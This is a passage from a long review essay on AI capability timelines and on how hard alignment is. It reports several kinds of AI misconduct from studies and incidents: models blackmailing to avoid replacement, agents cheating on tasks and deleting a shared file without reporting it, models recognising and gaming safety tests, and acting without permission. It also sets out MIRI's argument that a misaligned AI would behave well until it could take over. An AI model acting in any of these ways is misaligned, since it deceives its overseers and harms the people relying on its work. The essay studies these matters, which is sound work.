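| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |

Many people criticized the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In that piece, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed the answer. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

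Exaggeration would distort the trend less if it were constant. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from a factor of 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because the model behind the last survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower. Even the growth rate, the most important number in the calculation, is therefore based on survey opinions that one person then adjusted.

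Kwa used a measure that is harder to exaggerate: Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a Cobb-Douglas model gives a total speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa argues that every standard way of combining coding with other work gives more than 2. A commenter added that if the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would never have produced more than twice as much code. The argument holds only if each new line is worth as much as an old one, and people who can produce code with little effort probably write some that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

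The remaining inputs are closer to guesses. Nobody has a good test of research taste. The speed-up of 20 that defines an Automated Coder is a judgement, and the full model's median is 32. Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 are modelling assumptions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 forecasters got better evidence than a survey. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks, from August to the end of October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic for the work.

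The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models, at least on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that scores had been rising by about 15 points a year and were now rising by about 29. METR's best estimate of the ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

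The estimate is especially sensitive to which companies' models METR includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from companies other than Anthropic. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

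Reasoning models are a poor explanation for this acceleration, even though Epoch AI estimates that they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first came out in 2024, so they were already available for most of METR's baseline period.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

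Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the start. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might not have reached a firm conclusion even if they had seen it.

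Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

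### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If only the software part accelerates, it has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses 2 to 3.
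2. Software progress comes from labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the figure may be around 10.

Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 12 in informal emoji polls on Slack. Cotra found the match surprisingly good. She compares a tenfold speed-up to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams don't get proportionally more done.

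If the effect compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The move to 2027

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They reasoned roughly that progress was going at 1.9 times its old rate and that AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. This would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

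A rough calculation with the numbers above shows why their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Kokotajlo's August figures imply a coding speed-up of about 2.5 by November. If all research labour sped up that much, software progress would be about 1.66 times as fast, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. Software provides a little under half of the recent growth in effective compute, so overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

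How surprising this is depends on which of METR's estimates one uses. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress in the estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, its contribution is a factor of about 1.3, as the August figures would have suggested.

Lifland and colleagues accepted the higher number and tried several ways of turning it into a date for the SAR. Some need no feedback at all:

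- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration, leads to July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs.
- Each extra point on the capabilities index now seems to add more to the speed of research than the previous one did. Extending that pattern leads to December 2027 if the staff surveys are accurate, and to July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier.
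- A toy model of Davidson's, which assumes that software can improve itself without extra chips, leads to superintelligence in about a year, and so to a SAR sometime in 2027.

Filtering their full model to match METR's estimate gave the earliest date, February 2027. The simulated futures that passed the filter were unusual, with AI typically having the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining futures had been accelerating less sharply.

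Filtering a model in this way keeps its structure and assumes that the surprise came from unlikely input values. That is a strange assumption for a model that has just failed badly, and the group also looked for faults in the structure. It reached no firm conclusion and called the analysis highly preliminary. The first possible fault it listed is that AI just short of an Automated Coder may speed up research more than the model allows. If so, the feedback starts earlier than in the August forecasts.

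The group's forecast of a SAR in 2027 depends heavily on the acceleration continuing and being as large as METR thinks. It doesn't depend on the filtered model being right, because the simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

### The case against 2027

The most detailed reply came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out training computation as the main cause but not the computation Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more chips, since they would otherwise have to wait to test their extra ideas.

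For AI to have made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software progress has to be about 2.5 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that would require labour to speed up by a factor of 5.3 on its own, but only by 2.5 if Anthropic expanded its experiments by the same factor. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that with this correction AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

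He infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for how many it used. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, who should get the credit is also debatable. But the distinction matters for a forecast because AI can't produce chips and money as quickly as it produces code, so an acceleration that needs both chips and money will slow when either runs short.

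Tadepalli also doubts that the researchers are working anywhere near 7 or 12 times as fast. He tests the claim by calculating what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. He assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a team that AI makes 7 times faster does the work of a team 49 times its size. On these assumptions, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its AI, and should also rather lose 91% of its experiment compute. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

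OpenAI asked its researchers this kind of question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computation, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The agreement between two different questions is reassuring. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and was already useful for research, so the answers leave out whatever it contributed. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

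Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence against a runaway lead. Its best public model was competitive in November, though six months earlier it had looked far weaker than its rivals' models. If the quality of a company's internal AI determined how fast it could progress, DeepMind should have kept falling behind. However, DeepMind may have been using better AI internally than outsiders knew, and he accepts that there is probably still a gap.

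Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work supports the same conclusion, but he had to rely on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. He calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic is simply further ahead than OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's report seriously but changed his forecast less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies went at full speed and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the sudden change in forecasts came from people correcting their earlier failure to believe what the companies had been telling them.

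A SAR is also not yet AI that transforms the economy. Lifland and colleagues forecast that TED-AI might follow before 2028. They assume that a SAR can get there mostly by doing more AI research. Many people with longer timelines think the hard part comes after the SAR, because AI will need data from fields where nobody can score answers automatically and results take months or years. Tadepalli finds this plausible. METR's assessment provides no evidence either way, since it measured progress on well-specified tasks inside an AI company.

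Alongside its new date, the AI Futures Project called for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, because it thinks companies are not on track to align a SAR by the time they can build one.

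## How hard alignment is, and what would count as solving it

The AI Futures Project can't judge that companies are not on track without some idea of how far they still have to go. Capability forecasters can at least argue about a number, such as Cotra's requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP. That number may be wrong, but anyone with the data can tell whether a training run has reached it, and records of how fast training runs grow go back years. Alignment has no agreed criterion for success, and nobody has measured how much of any input it requires. There are trends, such as how often AI agents cheat, but these come from systems whose work people can mostly still check, and nobody knows whether the trends will continue once people can't.

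### What would count as solving it

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, have avoided a takeover by them, and can get a significant portion of their benefits. In a later essay with the same title, Carlsmith distinguishes this from avoiding the problem and from solving it forever or completely.

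That definition describes a good outcome, but people would find out whether they had reached it only after taking the risk. They need a standard of evidence to know beforehand.

The most demanding standard is a mathematical proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues wrote that this would need a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions stay acceptable within that model. Engineers have done something similar for small programs. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years. The team could assume that the hardware worked as described, but a proof that an AI will not harm anyone has to assume a correct description of people and of everything the AI could do to them.

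A less demanding standard is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough in one setting. Regulators already use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. METR's *Notes* describe a small example from September 2026. Researchers had built a monitor that blocks individual actions by AI agents during tests. They listed the claims that would have to hold for it to work, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps.

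For whole models, the nearest equivalent is a company's risk report with an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

A safety case also needs a threshold for "safe enough". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate failure rates that low. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million runs, engineers need about three million runs without a failure, all under conditions like those the system will face in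 use. The safety case must therefore also rest on some understanding of why failures are unlikely.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, proposes a nearer goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align superintelligence themselves. A capability forecast can help estimate when a model will be that good, but meeting the goal also requires a safety case that justifies trusting it.

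Companies may never clearly meet any of these criteria. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts a "fairly ambiguous situation" in which companies don't know whether superhuman AI is safe and must either gamble on deploying it or hold it back.

### Chris Olah's scale

In June 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a chart of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it has been open since 1971. Olah drew three probability distributions over the scale, one for Anthropic. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* explains the idea behind the chart, which was that research raises the chance of a good outcome by dealing with one level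 of difficulty after another.

Each level implies a different kind of timeline.

| Level | What alignment would be like | What a forecaster could say about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Ordinary training produces it | The capability forecast covers both |
| Steam engine | Trial and error, with failures that people survive | It depends on how many rounds of repair fit in before AI becomes too dangerous to get wrong |
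| Apollo | A huge planned programme | It depends on money and staff |
| P versus NP | Somebody has to find a missing idea | Only a yearly chance of discovery |
| Impossible | No method works | Never, so the choice is whether to build the AI |

*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 essay, estimates the work involved in two of the levels. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and Apollo a couple of orders of magnitude higher. If that means 100 times as much, Apollo took 1.5 to 3 million person-years.

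A thousand people working at a constant pace would solve alignment in 15 to 30 years if it is as hard as the steam engine was, and in 1,500 to 3,000 years if it is as hard as the Apollo program was. If AI doubled their output every year, these times would fall to four or five years and about eleven years. Automation could therefore make the difference in difficulty matter much less, provided that the work can be divided up and AI does its share well. It would help much less if progress depends on a single missing idea. The essay concludes that the work will very likely not be finished in time.

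The steam-engine level is also less reassuring than it sounds. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, and American engineers published their first standard code for boilers in 1915. Boilers kept exploding in between, and one explosion, on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,000 people. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* takes this level to mean that today's methods work all the way to superintelligence, progress is fairly slow, and test results carry over to the real world. It expresses doubt that companies and governments would succeed even then, unless they took the risk more seriously.

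### Does undecidability make alignment impossible?

The best-known argument for the impossible end of the scale comes from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied it to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021):

1. Suppose someone has a checker that can tell, for any program at all, whether running it will harm people.
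2. Take any program *P*. Write a new program that runs *P* in a sealed simulation and then, if *P* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when *P* stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such checker.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for every program. Designers can choose a program they can analyse and refuse to run anything else, as the seL4 team did. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI models. They propose building AI from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every run to end. Like the claimed proof that AGI is intractable, the argument from undecidability treats a limit on solving every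 case as a limit on solving the particular case we need.

However, unlike the seL4 team, today's developers choose a network design, training data and rewards, and training then sets billions of parameters that nobody can read like code. A network that runs for a fixed number of steps always stops, so Turing's theorem doesn't rule out checking it. Checking is hard because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to check against. These are reasons to expect alignment by proof to be very hard with present methods, but they don't settle whether it is possible.

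Even Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI ruin* (2022) that he wasn't calling any of alignment's difficulties impossible if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the missing solutions to a small change in the formula inside each artificial neuron. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped curve that made deep networks very hard to train. Researchers eventually found that max(*x*, 0), about the simplest alternative, works much better. Alignment may have equally simple solutions that nobody will find in time.

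### MIRI's case for a single try

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects present methods to fail on superhuman AI. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the case roughly as follows:

1. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects whatever gets in the way. An AI that can do this keeps steering towards particular outcomes.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once they could make junk food.
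3. Whatever its goal, an AI is more likely to achieve it if nobody shuts it down or changes the goal. A capable AI with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to behave well until it can win.
4. Every safe test takes place where the AI can't take over, so passing doesn't show what the AI would do if it could.

A theory that predicted an AI's later behaviour from its training could fill the gap. MIRI thinks researchers are nowhere near having one, that they could properly test it only once, and that humanity would go extinct if it were wrong. It thinks the work might take several generations of researchers. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

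The fourth step is MIRI's most important theoretical claim. If having a real chance to take over changes an AI's behaviour, a thousand successful tests without that chance provide very little evidence of how it would behave with one. On Olah's scale, this makes the number of retries matter more than the total amount of work.

The usual reply is that people will get more than one chance. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that its conclusions depend on a very fast takeoff. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues the point more fully in Transformer's article. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only a little better than the last ones. If he's right,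 people can fail many times and learn from it.

This is a good argument against a sudden jump. Early models have also tried to deceive their testers and done it badly, which gave people a warning. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, and if that holds, there would be about half as much time for each round of repair. A model that can predict that an attempt would fail also has a reason not to make one, so the warnings could stop while the danger grows.

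### Leike's case that it looks solvable

Leike was worried in early 2025, when models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating and lying. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well". His main evidence is automated auditing:

1. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as a threat to shut the model down unless it harms people.
2. The auditor tries to make the model under test misbehave.
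3. A separate AI judge scores the transcript.

Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's new models improved greatly on this measure, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Simple fixes worked surprisingly well. A modest amount of extra training material reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid replacement, to essentially zero.

Leike acknowledges that this is alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models do. He is optimistic about the harder problem because, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2023, he thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, people can check the work of an automated researcher about as capable as they are. That researcher can then work on aligning its successor, and if humans could have solved that problem, it can too.

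Every generation has to pass alignment on intact. If each has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60%. Leike also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work with no clear right answer, which he says includes automated alignment research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three attempts at such research at Arcadia Impact, and stresses that people need better tools to tell whether the results are useful.

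A commenter on Leike's post raised what may be the most serious difficulty, which is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different ones. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three copies with identical blind spots still miss it 20% of the time. Developers could use models from different companies, though these also learn from much the same text.

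### Hubinger's case that the hard part lies ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts most of Leike's evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's values, fully thought through, over a typical person's. He still gives substantial probability to alignment being at the Apollo level of difficulty, because in his view little of the evidence so far bears on whether it is that hard.

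He divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it still behaves well where nobody can check. When he wrote, researchers had barely encountered the first problem. They had encountered the second only in an easy form, because the misbehaving models wrote out their bad reasoning where anyone could read it.

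In early 2024, Hubinger had put probabilities on three ways for inner alignment to fail catastrophically:

| Source of the failure | Chance given in early 2024 | What he thought in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character already latent in the model | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
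| Heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered |

A theoretical argument supports the last row. Training an AI to run a business for years, for example, rewards it for gathering money and influence. Enough training of this kind could create an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would want to look aligned so that nobody changes those goals, and training that rewards only results could not then correct them.

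Hubinger expects trouble when people can no longer check an AI's work, which could happen well before the AI is able to take over, the boundary in MIRI's argument. His argument also leaves more room for research than MIRI's. Tools that read a model's internal activity might keep working after its behaviour stops being informative. Researchers can also deliberately train small models to be misaligned, then test whether they can predict which training methods produce which results. He calls for a science that makes such predictions, which would be the kind of theory that alignment forecasts lack.

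OpenAI's *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (2026) provides some later evidence on long tasks, from a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Among other failures, it took unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. Longer tasks did bring a new problem, as Hubinger expected, but the problem wasn't an agent hiding goals of its own. OpenAI then built tests from the incidents and found that doing better on them also led to safer behaviour in real use, which fits Leike's view.

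### Can measurement stand in for theory?

Without a theory, forecasters could still extrapolate a measured trend, as they do for capability. The best public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's own pages and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

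| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating on small tasks matters if it is a sign of more serious problems, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that supports this, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

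A low cheating rate is harder to interpret, because a model may cheat less when it recognises that it is being tested. On another cheating benchmark, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan had found the two about equal. In one test designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but this fell to 7% when a line was added stating that the test measured agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that part of Fable 5.2's good record depends on recognising the test.

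METR's *Notes* report that investigators compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found recent models increasingly able to tell them apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

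The distortion can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score substantially if the stated purpose was right and lowered it substantially if it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line there also hinted at the purpose.

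Passing an alignment test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model recognises the test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model passes 95% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51%. A failure would still lower it to 33%, so a failure remains more informative than a pass.

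In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. About two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. Alignment can evidently get worse from one version to the next, so a smooth curve is a poor way to forecast it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from fixing the cause and how much from the model getting better at handling tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of an earlier model's safety report, argues that scores on everyday tasks don't support general claims about alignment, and that companies should say "better on the evals"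 if that is what they mean.

Outside researchers are starting to check how good alignment tests are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month project on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning goes on. If that continues, scores could improve without alignment improving, just when developers rely on the scores most.

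## Putting dates on alignment research

Companies and researchers have set dates for alignment even though they disagree about what would count as finishing it. Most of these dates are based on when someone expects to need a solution, and very few on an estimate of how much work is left.

### Deadlines set by need

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team, Superalignment, four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI reasoned that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that a solution had to come first. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a person, then run many copies of it to do the remaining research. The announcement included no estimate of how much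 research would remain.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after it began. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the fifth of computing power it had been promised. As with the fusion plan of 1976, nobody can tell whether the date was realistic, because the resources it depended on were never provided.

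In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set his company the narrower goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Amodei bet that a more ambitious version, something like a brain scan for AI, would take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035. He also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. His goal is much closer to that date than to his forecast for the research.

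Anthropic still has time to meet the goal, but it will be hard to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has and so how many would count as "most". *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that interpretability tools can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he still thinks the work is worth funding because it can help with the systems that come before it.

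In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's next dated goals, an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. Pachocki supported the goals by arguing that models could already do tasks that took people about five hours, and that he expected better algorithms and more computation per problem to let them do much longer ones. These are capability goals, though OpenAI hopes the same systems will work on alignment.

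OpenAI published no test for what counts as an intern. In mathematics, its models were well past that level by October 2026. The evidence is weaker in AI research, where the trades that OpenAI's researchers said they would accept to keep their newest AI imply that it speeds up their work by a factor of only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote around the time of the first deadline that internal results led him to expect recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, in a few years. His expectation is consistent with the March 2028 goal but doesn't confirm that OpenAI will meet it.

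### Wentworth's yearly Plan

The independent researcher John Wentworth made a rarer kind of estimate, of how long alignment research itself would take, and has reported on his progress at the end of most years since.

Wentworth thinks researchers are still confused about basic matters, such as what it means for a system to have a goal. He approaches these questions through natural abstraction, the idea that the physical world makes certain concepts useful to any mind. *The Plan − 2025 Update* illustrates this with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out nearly everything an observer knew about their motion. After that, the energy, number of particles and volume summarise all that anyone can predict, so even a superintelligence would have to use those quantities. If the concepts people care about work in a similar way, researchers could learn to find them inside an AI. *The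 Plan − 2023 Version* then proposes choosing a good one and making it the target of the AI's search.

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth estimated that AGI was probably 10 to 15 years away and gave his plan a better than 50% chance of working in time. He was optimistic largely because he expected the field to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap within about five years. He based that estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that he had privately expected the whole plan to take eight years, with three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice.

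| End of | Wentworth's assessment |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% chance of working in time |
| 2022 | On schedule or slightly ahead, and a 40% guess that the field would converge on one main problem within one to two years |
| 2024 | Chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%", and the hope of a shared roadmap mostly gone |
| 2025 | No new probability, and a search for the next major piece of theory |

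*The Plan − 2024 Update* estimates that Wentworth and his colleague David would have to become three or four times as productive to be on track. They had spent several months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. It didn't work well, and they learned little from the failure. A commenter on the 2025 update thought they still weren't moving at the pace Wentworth had said he needed.

The roadmap's five years end this month. Wentworth could still succeed, since AGI hasn't arrived and the eight years counted from 2021 last until the end of 2029. But he judged himself on schedule in 2022, and two years later he had given up his main reason for optimism. He knew how much theory he had produced but could only guess what fraction of the necessary theory that was.

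### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Another way to estimate when a hard problem will be solved is to look at how long similar problems took. Mathematical conjectures have unusually good records because both the conjecture and its proof have publication dates.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette analyzed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and couldn't reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being proved each year. At that rate, the average wait is 100 years and the median is 69, because a few problems stay open for centuries and raise the average. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, also used Wikipedia and estimated a half-life of about 100 years, or roughly a 0.7% chance of proof each year.

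Anyone estimating how quickly problems get solved has to count the ones that are still open. Suppose mathematicians have solved 60 conjectures after an average of 50 years, while 40 others have been open for an average of 75 years. The solved ones alone suggest a rate of 1 in 50, or 2% a year. But all 100 conjectures together were open for 6,000 conjecture-years, and 60 were solved, which is a rate of 1% a year.

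The choice of problems distorts the result more, and in both directions. A conjecture that somebody settles in a month rarely gets a name or a Wikipedia page, so famous conjectures make mathematics look slow. But some problems become famous only because somebody solved them, while unsolved ones of the same age are forgotten, which makes progress look faster than it was.

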